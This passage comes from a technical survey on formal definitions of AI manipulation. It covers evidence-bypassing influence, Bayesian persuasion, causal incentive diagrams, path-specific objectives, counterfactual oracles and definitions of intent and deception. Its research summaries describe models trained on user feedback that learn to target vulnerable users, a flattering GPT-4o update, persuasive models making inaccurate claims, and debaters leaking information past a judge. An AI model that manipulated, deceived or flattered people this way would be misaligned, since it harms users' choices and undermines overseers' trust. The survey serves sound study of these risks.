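for every person h. The message may change the person's choice C as much as its evidence warrants, or even more, but two messages with the same evidence must have the same effect. Any difference between their effects is evidence-bypassing influence.

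The formula has the same structure as Critch's, with evidence in place of perceptions. Nobody appears to have published it as a definition of manipulation, but *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) makes the distinction the formula needs by modeling a message as a framing and a signal. The framing sets the reader's prior belief, possibly in a way that no rule of probability justifies, and the reader then updates that belief on the signal by Bayes' rule.

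Suppose the facts about two plans are 1.5 times as probable if A is the better plan as they are if B is. A reader who starts at even odds ends up 40% confident that B is better. If an urgent framing first moves the reader to 70% for B, the same facts leave them at about 61%. The reader handles the facts correctly in both cases, but favors A in the first and B in the second.

To measure this influence, a tester can give half of the users a calm version of some facts and the other half an urgent version of the same facts. If 50% of the calm group and 70% of the urgent group choose option B, then 60% choose B overall. The entropy of the choice is 0.971 bits overall and averages 0.941 bits once we know the version, so the framing has about 0.03 bits of influence on the choice. Both groups saw the same facts, so all of this influence bypasses the evidence.

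The figure looks tiny, although the framing added 20 people in every 100 to the users of B, and it would be smaller still if the assistant rarely used the urgent version. As with hidden objectives, it is safer to limit the total variation distance. For any two messages m and m′ with the same evidence, the condition becomes

TV(P(C | do(M = m), h), P(C | do(M = m′), h)) ≤ δ

where do(M = m) means that the tester intervenes to send message m.

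This version counts as manipulation the unvarying flattery that the relational definition misses, because a tester can remove the compliments, keep the facts and see whether fewer people buy. The tester doesn't need to know the assistant's objective or have access to the model, which is a considerable advantage for AI systems whose objectives nobody can identify.

However, the adviser on commission satisfies the condition. "Take A" and "take B" carry different evidence, and there is no other message with the same evidence as either one to compare it with. The user gives the recommendation more weight than it deserves, but the condition doesn't limit how much weight people give to evidence.

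### True statements, chosen by someone with a goal

Selective truth is a harder test, because nothing in the message is false or irrelevant. Suppose plan B has ten reviews, five good and five bad. A good plan gets a good review 70% of the time and a bad plan gets one 30% of the time, so the ten reviews leave the odds even. An assistant on commission passes on only the five good ones. A user who takes these for a fair sample multiplies the odds by 7/3 five times and concludes that the odds are 69 to 1 that B is good. The user's arithmetic is right, and if X is the set of reviews in the message, the message satisfies the evidence-only condition.

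The user didn't know how the assistant selected the reviews, but selection can influence even someone who knows exactly how it was done. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to run and must report the result honestly. Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, since each defendant is probably innocent. If the investigation reveals the whole truth, the judge convicts the 30% who are guilty.

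Among 100 defendants, 30 of whom are guilty, the prosecutor's best investigation implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An implicated defendant is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing how the investigation works and updating correctly on every result.

The prosecutor's investigation doesn't make the judge more accurate. If she acquits everyone, she is right in 70 cases out of 100. With the investigation, she is right about all 30 guilty defendants and 40 of the innocent ones, which is also 70, even though her verdict now carries about 0.28 bits of information about guilt. There is no manipulation under the evidence-only condition either, because the verdict depends on the report only through its evidence. Under the relational definition, there is some if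 we compare this prosecutor with an investigator who wants only the truth, since an innocent defendant's chance of conviction rises from 0 to 3/7.

The example assumes that the prosecutor commits to an investigation before seeing its result. Kamenica (2019) notes in a review that the outcomes would be the same if the prosecutor publicly chose how much to find out and then decided which verifiable findings to reveal. A company that releases a trained model has made a similar commitment, because it has fixed how the model will respond to each fact. Its users are in a worse position than the judge because they don't know what the company has fixed.

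True evidence can also lead to a worse choice. The researcher whose question prompted Armstrong's 2019 argument showed this with a two-armed bandit, a gambling machine with two levers. A player expects the first lever to pay 1 on average and the second to pay 2, but they actually pay 1/2 and 2/3. The player is too optimistic about both levers but correctly prefers the second.

An informant then shows the player many genuine results from the second lever. The player learns that it pays about 2/3, still believes that the first pays 1, and switches to the first, which is worse. If the noise in each result has a variance of 1, like the player's initial uncertainty, four results that average 2/3 are enough to cause the switch. A player who can keep pulling typically finds the first lever disappointing and switches back after about three pulls, but someone who chooses a pension or a surgeon only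 once can't correct the mistake this way. The researcher would call this manipulation if the informant did it on purpose. The evidence-only condition doesn't distinguish deliberate from accidental cases, because it ignores purpose and every result was true.

### How much a persuaded person can gain

The judge gained nothing from the prosecutor's investigation. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies the most a user can gain from an AI that reveals information only to serve its own goal. In the paper's model, the truth is a list of n yes-or-no facts. The user scores a point for each fact they guess correctly, and the AI scores a point each time the user guesses "yes", whether or not the guess is right. As in the courtroom, the user knows how the AI selects its messages.

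Together, the user and the AI can score at most 2 points when the true answer is "yes" and at most 1 when it is "no". In the courtroom, where "yes" means guilty, the average total is therefore at most 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3 points per defendant. With the best investigation, the prosecutor averages 0.6 points, which leaves the judge at most 0.7, the score she gets by acquitting everyone.

To bound the user's share in general, Yachbes and Tardos find a strategy that always earns the AI a decent score. The AI draws a decoy list at random from the user's prior and tells the user that the truth is one of two lists, without saying which. If either list has "yes" for a fact, the user is at least 50% sure of "yes" and can guess it. The AI's best strategy must earn at least as much as this one, which leaves the user at most halfway between their score without the AI and a perfect score. Since the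 user can expect to get at least half the facts right without the AI, the AI can multiply their score by at most 3/2.

If the facts are independent of one another, the user gains nothing, because the AI can use the prosecutor's trick on each fact separately. Connected facts are harder to hide, since a message about one may reveal something about another. In an example with six connected facts, a user who would get 3.1 right on average without the AI gets 3.9 with it, a factor of about 1.26. The largest possible factor lies between 1.26 and 1.5, but Yachbes and Tardos leave its exact value open.

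These are the best results a user can get from an AI that pursues its own goal perfectly. An honest AI would get the user all n points. A user who wrongly thinks the AI is honest can do worse than with no AI, as the user who trusted the adviser on commission did.

Proposals to control powerful AI systems by having them argue before a weaker judge face a similar problem. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater who wins a correct verdict with accurate claims can still convey information about an unrelated question through its choice of which truths to present, how to frame them and in what order. In their model, the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds even when each round conveys very little.

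### What persuasive AI systems say

Experiments suggest that AI systems persuade people mainly with factual claims. If they persuaded mainly through tone or flattery, the evidence-only condition would detect most of their influence. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their opinion on one of 707 political issues. They randomly assigned each model one of eight persuasion strategies.

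Providing facts and evidence was the most effective strategy. It moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the person's moral values did worse than the plain instruction, and adapting the message to what the model knew about the person added only about 0.4 points. The number of checkable claims a model made explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among models trained by commercial developers.

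*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* cites similar results from Lin and co-authors, whose AI systems persuaded voters in the US, Canada and Poland with relevant facts. It also cites an earlier study by Matz and co-authors that found a clear benefit from tailoring messages to people's psychological profiles, so the evidence on personalisation is mixed.

The claims are mostly accurate, but less so when the models are more persuasive. Hackenburg's team checked 466,769 of them with a language model that could search the web, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% under the strategy of providing facts and 78% under other strategies. In the conditions the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, the models made about 22 claims per conversation and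 30% were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average condition.

The inaccuracy doesn't seem to cause the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. They found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims.

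Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with skilled people, including world champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI systems were more persuasive than every group. They had a 4.1-point advantage over debaters who had practised with the AI and studied its arguments. This advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to messages as short and slow as the debaters', which also cut its claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

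The people being persuaded could barely tell inaccurate claims from accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. They were as likely to feel they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims might persuade more, but they cannot distinguish between them with their data. Each claim may add a little weight. A long list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. Or people may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, whatever is on it. The first two reasons are compatible with the evidence-only condition, although the second resembles the selective reviews. The third is evidence-bypassing influence if a list padded with irrelevant claims would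 have persuaded people just as much.

A follow-up in September 2026 gives weak evidence that the AI's long, quick messages did not work by overwhelming people's judgement. Opinions that people form without much scrutiny tend to fade faster, so if the messages had worked that way, the AI's effect should have faded faster than that of human persuaders. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or 14% of its original size, while the human persuaders had kept 5% of theirs. But the human effect was by then too small to distinguish from zero, so the comparison is uncertain.

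### Who decides what counts as evidence

Whether the evidence-only condition permits the influence in these cases depends on the definition of X, the evidence in the message. If X is everything the message asserts, the condition permits both lies and selective reviews. If X includes only accurate claims, a false claim that changes someone's choice is influence that bypasses the evidence. So is much of the persuasion in the Hackenburg experiments, where inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones. The condition would still permit the five good reviews.

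To exclude them, X has to be what a reader would infer from the message if they knew how the assistant decides what to say. Such a reader would know that the assistant had left out five bad reviews and would stay at even odds. The message then carries the same evidence as the full set of ten, so any difference between the user's choices in the two cases counts as bypassing the evidence.

On this reading, tone can be evidence too. *Information Design With Large Language Models* assumes that readers interpret a framing through a shared convention about when people use it. If advisers sound urgent 7/3 times as often when B is the better plan as when it isn't, a reader whose confidence in B rises from 50% to 70% on hearing an urgent tone has responded correctly. An assistant that sounds urgent regardless of the facts exploits the convention without following it. We can tell whether an assistant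 follows the convention only by comparing its tone in executions where B is better with its tone in executions where it isn't.

Developers have an interest in defining evidence broadly. Independent fact-checkers are more neutral, but they usually judge one claim at a time, and each of the five reviews would pass. We also can't leave the decision to users during the conversation, because people in the Hackenburg experiments rarely noticed false claims.

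Some cases also depend on the person's own values. A photograph of a diseased lung and a sentence about the risk of lung disease may convey the same fact, yet a smoker might say that the photograph taught them something the sentence hadn't. No fact-checker can overrule that, because how much the disease should matter to the smoker isn't a question of fact. One solution is to show people both versions and ask whether they accept that the difference between them changed their mind. This works only if people choose to look at the comparison, though, and participants in the DISARM pilot rarely opened the panel that offered one.

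## Incentives to influence the human

A test on users can show that an assistant's flattery sells plans, but only after the assistant has flattered them. Before running such a test, developers can ask whether the way they reward an AI gives it an incentive to influence people. Researchers study this with causal influence diagrams, which show how an AI's decision affects its reward and through which variables.

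### Reading an incentive from a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a set of points joined by arrows. One point represents the AI's decision, one represents its utility (the score it maximises), and the rest represent other relevant factors. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another, and an arrow into the decision shows what the AI can observe when it decides.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use the example of a recommender that chooses posts to get clicks. Its designers want it to suit each user's interests, but not to use polarising posts to make the user click more predictably. The recommender has a model of the user's original opinions and picks posts based on that model. The posts then reach the clicks by two routes:

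```
posts → clicks
posts → influenced opinions → clicks
```

Suppose a plain post leaves the user calm, a political post makes them angry, and they click with these probabilities:

| Post | Calm user | Angry user |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40% | 40% |
| Political | 30% | 60% |

A recommender that maximises clicks shows the political post because the user clicks on it 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the plain post. To test whether this choice depends on the anger the political post causes, we can keep that post but give the user the mood they would have had after the plain one. The user then clicks 30% of the time. This test combines the post from one execution with the mood from another, and no real execution contains both.

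An instrumental control incentive is an agent's incentive to influence a variable as a means to its own utility. Everitt and colleagues define it with this kind of comparison. The incentive exists for a variable X if, for every optimal policy π* and some alternative decision d,

E_π*[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E_π*[U | o]

Here o is what the agent observes, U is its utility, and U_{X_d} is the utility it would get if X took the value d would have produced while everything else followed the actual decision. In the example, the two sides are 30% and 60%, so the recommender has an incentive to influence the user's mood.

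This calculation needs the click probabilities, but Everitt and colleagues also prove a criterion that needs only the arrows. A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to the utility. The user's influenced opinions lie on such a path, and so do the clicks, which is harmless. The user's original opinions don't, because no arrow leads to them from the posts, so the recommender can't choose them even though it would benefit from doing so.

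A diagram with a path admits an incentive, which means only that there could be one, and the diagram can't show how strong it is. If angry users clicked on political posts no more often than calm ones, the recommender would have no incentive to anger anyone, but a designer who didn't know this would draw the same arrows. A diagram without a path proves that there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are, as long as no arrows are missing. A designer who forgets that posts change opinions will find no incentive to change them.

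In the adviser example, the commission depends on the user's choice, so a path runs from the recommendation through the choice to the commission. The criterion also flags a neutral adviser who earns a point whenever the user ends up with the better plan, because that point depends on the user's choice too. It doesn't flag an adviser who earns the point for recommending the better plan, because no path to the point runs through the user. These last two advisers might say exactly the same things, so an incentive to influence someone is a poor definition of manipulation on its own.

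What an AI can gain by changing people also depends on how long a period it maximises reward over. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender can't make someone addicted in a single step, but could do so gradually if it maximised engagement over many steps. They note the irony that platforms considered long-term metrics partly to reduce clickbait.

### Rewarding an AI as if it had no influence

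Everitt and colleagues suggest that designers reward the recommender for predicted clicks, using a separately trained model of the user's preferences. Changing the user's opinions then doesn't increase the recommender's reward, though it still has a reason to choose posts that suit the user. The model must predict the clicks of the original user. If it learns from people whose opinions earlier posts have changed, its predictions, and therefore the reward, will reflect those changes. One remedy is to train the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if offered alone.

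Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise this idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want it to be and deliberately acting on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example, since it may be unethical for a company even to rank them. Designers would remove the reward an agent gets through its effect on those beliefs, rather than try to reward the right ones.

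A path-specific objective does this by scoring each action as if the delicate variable had developed under some default action, while the rest of the world responds to the action normally. If the default in our example is the plain post, the objective scores both posts as if the user's mood stayed calm. The political post then scores 30% and the plain post 40%, so the recommender shows the plain post.

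But suppose calm users click on the political post 50% of the time instead of 30%. Under the path-specific objective, the recommender compares 50% with 40% and selects the political post. The user becomes just as angry as before, although the recommender has no incentive to anger them, because the post that angers them is also the one a calm user prefers.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes an agent safe only if the delicate variable is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at influencing it are unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already withstand pressure from many directions. But they also consider that the content a user finds most interesting might be the content that would radicalise them. They regard stability as hard to prove and a matter of degree.

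The experimenters tested the method in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever topics they saw, and those who clicked on an article became more likely to return. Every ten steps, the experimenters replaced the least successful recommenders with copies of the most successful, which favoured recommenders that made users more predictable. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in preferences but did not stop it. They caused no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more because it kept showing people the same topics.

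An agent may also exploit influence that it didn't aim to have. In a smaller experiment, an agent can take a long path to an ice cream for 1 point or a short path for 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long one. If the second agent acts at random one time in ten, however, it sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then deliberately takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues often want an agent to adapt in this way. Similarly, an assistant that had made a user anxious with a clumsy remark could choose its next message to suit an anxious buyer.

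The objective also needs a baseline for the delicate variable. Farquhar and colleagues propose simulating what would have happened under a trusted policy, assuming a rule for how the variable changes naturally, or freezing it at its current value. As with the baseline for harm, no choice is neutral. Carroll and colleagues point out that people's views might become more polarised without the recommender. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't determine the path-specific effect, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

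### Scoring answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which limits the length of answers, and a counterfactual oracle, which limits what the AI can gain from its answers.

A random event occasionally seals the oracle's answer before anyone reads it, and the system later scores that answer against what actually happened. When people do read the answer, the oracle gets a constant score that nothing it writes can change. Suppose an oracle predicts each week which company's shares will perform best, and its answer is sealed in one week out of a hundred. It cannot raise its score by naming a company and so persuading investors to buy the shares, because its score depends on its answer only in the weeks when no investor sees it.

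In a diagram, this design removes the path from the answer through the reader to the score. That removes the oracle's incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions or to persuade a reader to release it. Like the low-bandwidth design, it requires an oracle that optimises only the score of its current answer, since one that also optimised later scores could gain from changing its readers' future behaviour.

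Honest answers can still influence people under this design. Suppose a bank asks how many customers will withdraw their savings next week. The oracle predicts the number for a week in which nobody reads its forecast. If the bank publishes the forecast, customers may panic and withdraw far more. The oracle didn't choose its forecast to cause the panic, and the forecast was accurate for the execution in which nobody reads it, but the customers are now in a different execution.

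The method also works only when someone can check an answer without having acted on it. An adviser that recommends insurance plans could be scored this way if insurers' records later showed which plan was better, but there are no such records for checking a counsellor's advice about whether to leave a marriage.

### Intention and deception

Diagrams show what an AI has an incentive to do, but a trained system may do something else. Carroll and colleagues therefore add intent, which concerns whether a system behaves "as if it is reasoning and pursuing an incentive". Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that it isn't precisely clear what "as if" means.

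Under one test, an agent intends an outcome if it would no longer prefer its action were that outcome guaranteed anyway. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If the insurance money were guaranteed, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the destruction of the car were guaranteed, he would still want to start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knew it would happen. Steps toward a goal also count as intended, so a robot that resists being switched off in order to fetch coffee intends to stay on.

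Formally, Ward and colleagues compare the agent's policy π with an alternative policy π̂. The agent intends the outcomes Y in the settings W if these are the smallest sets for which

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y fixed in W as it would be under π]

In other words, once the agent has the outcomes it wanted, the alternative is at least as good for it.

To apply this to the adviser on commission, suppose it gets 1 point whenever a user chooses B. It averages 0.75 points, while a neutral adviser would average 0.5. The difference comes from the quarter of executions in which A is better and the private coin toss leads the adviser to recommend B. If we guarantee that the user chooses B in those executions, the neutral adviser also averages 0.75. The adviser on commission therefore intends the user to choose B in exactly the executions where the user ends up with the worse plan.

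The result depends on the alternative policy. Compared with a policy that always recommends A and earns nothing, the adviser also intends the choice of B when B is better, since that choice provides two thirds of its points. This agrees with Klenk's view that the assistant manipulates even when its advice happens to be right. The comparison with the neutral policy agrees with the relational definition, under which there is no influence in that case. The definition of intent therefore raises the same disagreement over which execution is the baseline.

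Intention and instrumental control incentives have the same graphical criterion, a path from the decision through the outcome to the utility. Neither concept distinguishes good methods of influence from bad ones. In another example from Ward and colleagues, a user prefers comedy or drama and watches anything that matches that preference or is addictive. A recommender can get the user to watch every time by showing what they like or by showing addictive content, and it intends the user to watch in both cases.

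Ward and co-authors used similar ideas to define deception in 2023. As summarised in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023), an agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the proposition, and S doesn't believe it. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the proposition was false.

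A war game illustrates this. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. An attacker wants to attack only a weak defender, but sees only whether the defender holds its position or retreats. The defender gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for holding if strong or retreating if weak. A weak defender that retreats gets attacked and earns 1 point. If it holds, the attacker believes it is strong and stays away, so the defender earns 2. The weak defender therefore holds, which deceives the attacker. A strong defender also holds, but this isn't deception because the attacker's belief is true.

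By this definition, the adviser on commission deceives the user when it recommends B although A is better. The user acts as though B were better, which is false, and the adviser's recommendation doesn't depend on B being better. An assistant that passed on only the good reviews of a bad plan would also deceive, even though each review is genuine. But manipulation doesn't always involve deception, because guilt and flattery needn't produce a false belief. The mother who makes her daughter feel guilty doesn't deceive her.

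### What a tester can observe

An agent's utility and beliefs are usually hidden, so Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version of their definition. In this version, an agent intended an outcome if it changes its behaviour when a tester guarantees that outcome. The two versions agree for an agent that always adapts optimally to changes in its environment and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

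The behavioural test can reveal that a system doesn't pursue the reward it was trained on. In the video game CoinRun, the player has to collect a coin, which is always at the right-hand end of the default levels. When researchers placed a coin directly in front of an agent trained on these levels, it ignored the coin and ran to the end. It hadn't intended to get the coin, although coins had been the source of its reward. Agents trained with coins in varied places adapted, so they did intend to get them, even though a diagram of the reward would have been the same for both kinds of agent.

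Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They instructed it to make a user say "banana" and had the user ask about breakfast. GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user mentioned a banana at the start, it stopped hinting, but when the user mentioned an apple, it kept steering towards bananas. The objective was harmless but hidden from the user, and the researchers could identify it by changing what the user had already said.

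The same method could work on the adviser. A tester could tell the adviser that the user has already signed up for B and can't switch, then ask which plan is better. An adviser that recommended B only to sell it would no longer have a reason to. If its answer changed from B to A, that would be evidence that the earlier advice was meant to cause the purchase.

One GPT-4 result shows how this evidence can mislead. The model translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues consider two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the remark may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. An intervention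 on the user's situation can also change what the model knows or what it is trying to do. For example, telling an assistant that a sale is final might make it suspect a test.

### Whether manipulation requires a mind

Some researchers avoid mental terms for AI. Ward and colleagues cite Murray Shanahan, who warns against describing language models with words such as "believes" and "intends", and Pacchiardi and co-authors, who leave intent out of their definition of lying because it isn't clearly defined for language models. Ward and colleagues respond that a behavioural test lets people use the ordinary words precisely.

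However, the behavioural definition of intent applies to anything that adapts when we fix an outcome, so a thermostat that stops heating an already warm room counts as intending to warm it. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition covers a very broad range of systems, and they consider it more appropriate the better we can model a system as a rational agent. They say it is still uncertain whether language models fit that description.

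Philosophers also disagree about what intent human manipulation requires. Marcia Baron, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, holds that manipulators needn't be aware of an intent to manipulate, as long as they intend to achieve some aim and are reckless about how. On this view, a system that pursues sales by whatever works could manipulate without representing what it does as manipulation. Legal standards also differ between countries. Market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom, according to the survey by Carroll and colleagues.

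Carey and Everitt (2023) point out in *Human Control* that testers can check definitions based on behaviour without access to a system's internals or assumptions about its design, which is a practical reason to prefer them. Definitions that require intent are more useful for predicting what a system will do next. An accidental success may never recur, whereas a system that intends an outcome will look for another way to achieve it when the first fails. But a user who has bought the wrong plan is no better off if the assistant didn't intend it. It therefore seems sensible to leave intent out of a limit on influence and to use it when deciding how dangerous a violation is.

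### Models trained on users' approval

Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of their answers. The diagram has a path from the answer, through the user's beliefs and mood, to the rating, so it admits an incentive to influence the user. Carroll and colleagues warned in 2023 that models trained this way probably have an incentive to win approval by any available means. As a possible sign of this, they noted that language models often sound authoritative even when they are wrong.

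In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested the idea in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training language models with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive the users. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with the rest. Further safety training and using another model to filter outputs helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation.

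A test that averages over users could easily miss a model like this, because complete control over two users in a hundred shifts the group's choices by at most two percentage points. The users were simulated, so the experiment can't show how often real people would respond to the same tactics.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said it had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping the flattery in check. This wasn't a controlled experiment, so it can't isolate the effect of the ratings, but the diagram allows this kind of failure.

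### Explaining without caring what people believe

One way to stop reward from flowing through people's beliefs is to make the AI indifferent to what they believe, but Byrnes argues that such an AI couldn't explain anything well. Good teachers choose an example because they expect it to help, check whether the pupil has understood, and try another if not. Each step depends on wanting the pupil to end up in a particular state of mind. Removing every reward for that state would also remove the AI's reason to prefer a clear explanation to a confusing one.

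Sahbane and colleagues show a simple version of this problem in a second game. One player sees a number that is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2 and sends a signal to another player, who bets on the number. The first player usually scores when the bet is right, but one time in ten it can score more if the second player bets on the wrong number in a particular way. Trained normally, the first player learns to send honest signals except in those cases. When a path-specific objective removed its ability to influence the bet during training, its signals no longer affected its score, so it learned nothing and the second player could only guess.

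Their alternative was a shield, a program that checks each new policy and accepts it only if it isn't deceptive. Training starts from a policy known to be safe, and each accepted policy becomes the reference for the next check. In both the war game and the betting game, the shield led to the best honest policy, because the first player could still earn points by informing the second. But these are toy games in which the second player's strategy never changes, and the check tries every possible setting, which might be infeasible in larger problems. The shield also depends on having an initial safe policy and a formal definition of deception. Because it rejects only deceptive policies, it would permit flattery.

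A weaker response to Byrnes is to protect only some of a person's states of mind. Designers could reward an insurance assistant for a user's understanding of the plans and treat the user's values as delicate. The assistant would then have an incentive to influence whether the user understood a deductible, but not how much the user feared illness. This seems workable for insurance, but it is harder when facts change values. For example, an AI rewarded for a user's understanding would keep telling true stories about the suffering of pigs, and the user's values would change as a side effect.

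Indifference methods can also make an AI less safe when people need to know something. Carey and Everitt consider a chatbot whose training rewards long conversations. Indifference methods train it as though its actions couldn't affect whether the user asks it to stop. This removes its incentive to talk the user out of stopping, but gives it no reason to tell them anything that would make them want to stop.

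Carey and Everitt therefore require the AI to ensure that the human is vigilant, meaning that the human asks it to shut down whenever they would expect, given what they know, to be better off if it did. The AI must also obey, and shutting it down must never leave the human worse off than a neutral level. These conditions guarantee that the human benefits on average, but they still allow manipulation on other matters. An AI could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human would let it continue because the cure's benefit outweighed the manipulation's harm.

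Vigilance is also hard to train for, because it depends on what is actually good for the human. If designers could specify that completely, they could have the AI pursue it directly and would need the human's instructions much less. Carey and Everitt suggest partial methods, such as training an AI to describe the consequences of its plans or having AI advisers debate a plan's merits. Both methods depend on the AI having some incentive tied to what the human ends up believing.

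## What each definition excludes and lets through

Some of the five definitions are more alike than their vocabularies of causation, information and incentives suggest. Tschantz, Datta and colleagues proved in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) that noninterference, the security property behind the relational definition, is a statement about cause and effect. They were studying how websites use what they learn about visitors, without access to the websites' code.

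### Information flow as causal effect

In their definition, X has an effect on Y, given Z = z, if X has two possible values x₁ and x₂ for which

P(Y | do(X = x₁), do(Z = z)) ≠ P(Y | do(X = x₂), do(Z = z))

By the theorem, a system violates noninterference exactly when its protected input affects the output for some fixed setting of its other inputs. If we treat the adviser and its user as one system, the protected input is the hidden objective θ, the other input is the fact q, and the output is the choice C.

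To prove this, Tschantz and colleagues describe the system as a machine. Its next state depends, perhaps randomly, on its current state and inputs, and its output depends only on its state. They turn the machine into a causal model by writing an equation for each variable in terms of its direct causes. The model also has equations for the people who supply the inputs, who may react to earlier outputs.

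Intervening on all the inputs sets them to constants, replacing the equations that describe the people who supply them, but leaves the machine's own rules unchanged. The probability of any series of outputs is then the probability that the machine produces that series when given those inputs. Noninterference requires this probability to be the same for any two series of inputs that differ only in the protected one, so intervening on the protected input while the others stay fixed cannot change it.

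The last condition is hard to meet outside a laboratory. A tester who wants to know whether Google uses visitors' searches to choose advertisements can't hold the advertisers' bids fixed. Tschantz and colleagues suggest testing Google and its advertisers as one system. The test might then find an effect even if Google ignores the search when it selects advertisements, because Google could pass the search to an advertiser that changes its bid. Similarly, if an assistant reported a user's budget to an insurer that then changed the price of plan B, the tester would find an effect on the user's choice but couldn't attribute it to the assistant's advice.

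The theorem also assumes that both executions start from the same state, but nobody can reset Google or a person. Tschantz and colleagues prove that without a reset, any test that ever reports interference can be wrong, even with a complete record of inputs and outputs, because a machine that ignored its inputs could have produced the same outputs. A test that reports noninterference can also be wrong, because the machine might behave differently on an input that nobody tried. They therefore recommend randomised experiments, which give statistical evidence of an effect, as a drug trial does.

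### Setting a value and seeing it

The relational definition takes its ε bound from differential privacy, which shows why it matters whether a tester sets a variable or only observes it. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) gives the example of Ada and her son Byron, who take part in a survey about a genetic disease. Under the algorithm that publishes the result, changing one person's entry in the database multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε.

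Ada's genes influence Byron's, so anyone who sees Ada's entry also learns something about Byron's. The published figure can therefore be more strongly associated with Ada's entry than one would expect from ε. Some researchers concluded that differential privacy relies on a hidden assumption that people's data are unrelated, and others disagreed. Tschantz and colleagues side with the second group, arguing that the guarantee limits the effect of changing an entry by intervention. If a scientist altered Ada's entry in the database, Byron's would stay the same. When ε is 0, the guarantee is identical to noninterference.

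The guarantee still depends on which variable the scientist changes. Changing Ada's genes instead of her entry would affect the result through both her entry and Byron's, so the ratio could reach e^(2ε). Similarly, a company's decision to push plan B may change both the assistant's hidden objective and the advertisements the user sees. If each route can change the probability of a choice by a factor of e^ε, the decision can change it by a factor of e^(2ε). A tester who switches only the assistant's objective does not measure the effect of the advertisements.

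Tschantz and colleagues extend the bound to the effect of any variable on any other. A bound on how much θ affects the messages also applies to anything that depends on θ only through the messages, such as what the user later tells a friend. They warn that only some choices of variables give a reasonable guarantee. For example, limiting how much θ affects the assistant's greeting would not protect the user.

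The test's result also depends on who takes part. In one of their examples, an algorithm reads two people's entries, each 0, 1 or 2, and outputs a random bit, except that it always outputs 0 when both entries are 2. If nobody in the population has the value 2, changing one entry at a time never reveals the exception. Similarly, an assistant that pushes B only when it is on commission and the user mentions a recent bereavement would pass a test on volunteers who never mention one. The relational definition therefore has to hold for every person and every fact, not only those in the sample.

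### Effects and incentives

If a tester assigns hidden objectives at random, the objective affects the choice exactly when the choice carries information about the objective. The relational definition and the bit count therefore differ only in how they measure the size of that effect. The baseline definition instead limits the effect of the AI's presence, and the evidence-only definition limits the effect of the parts of a message that carry no evidence.

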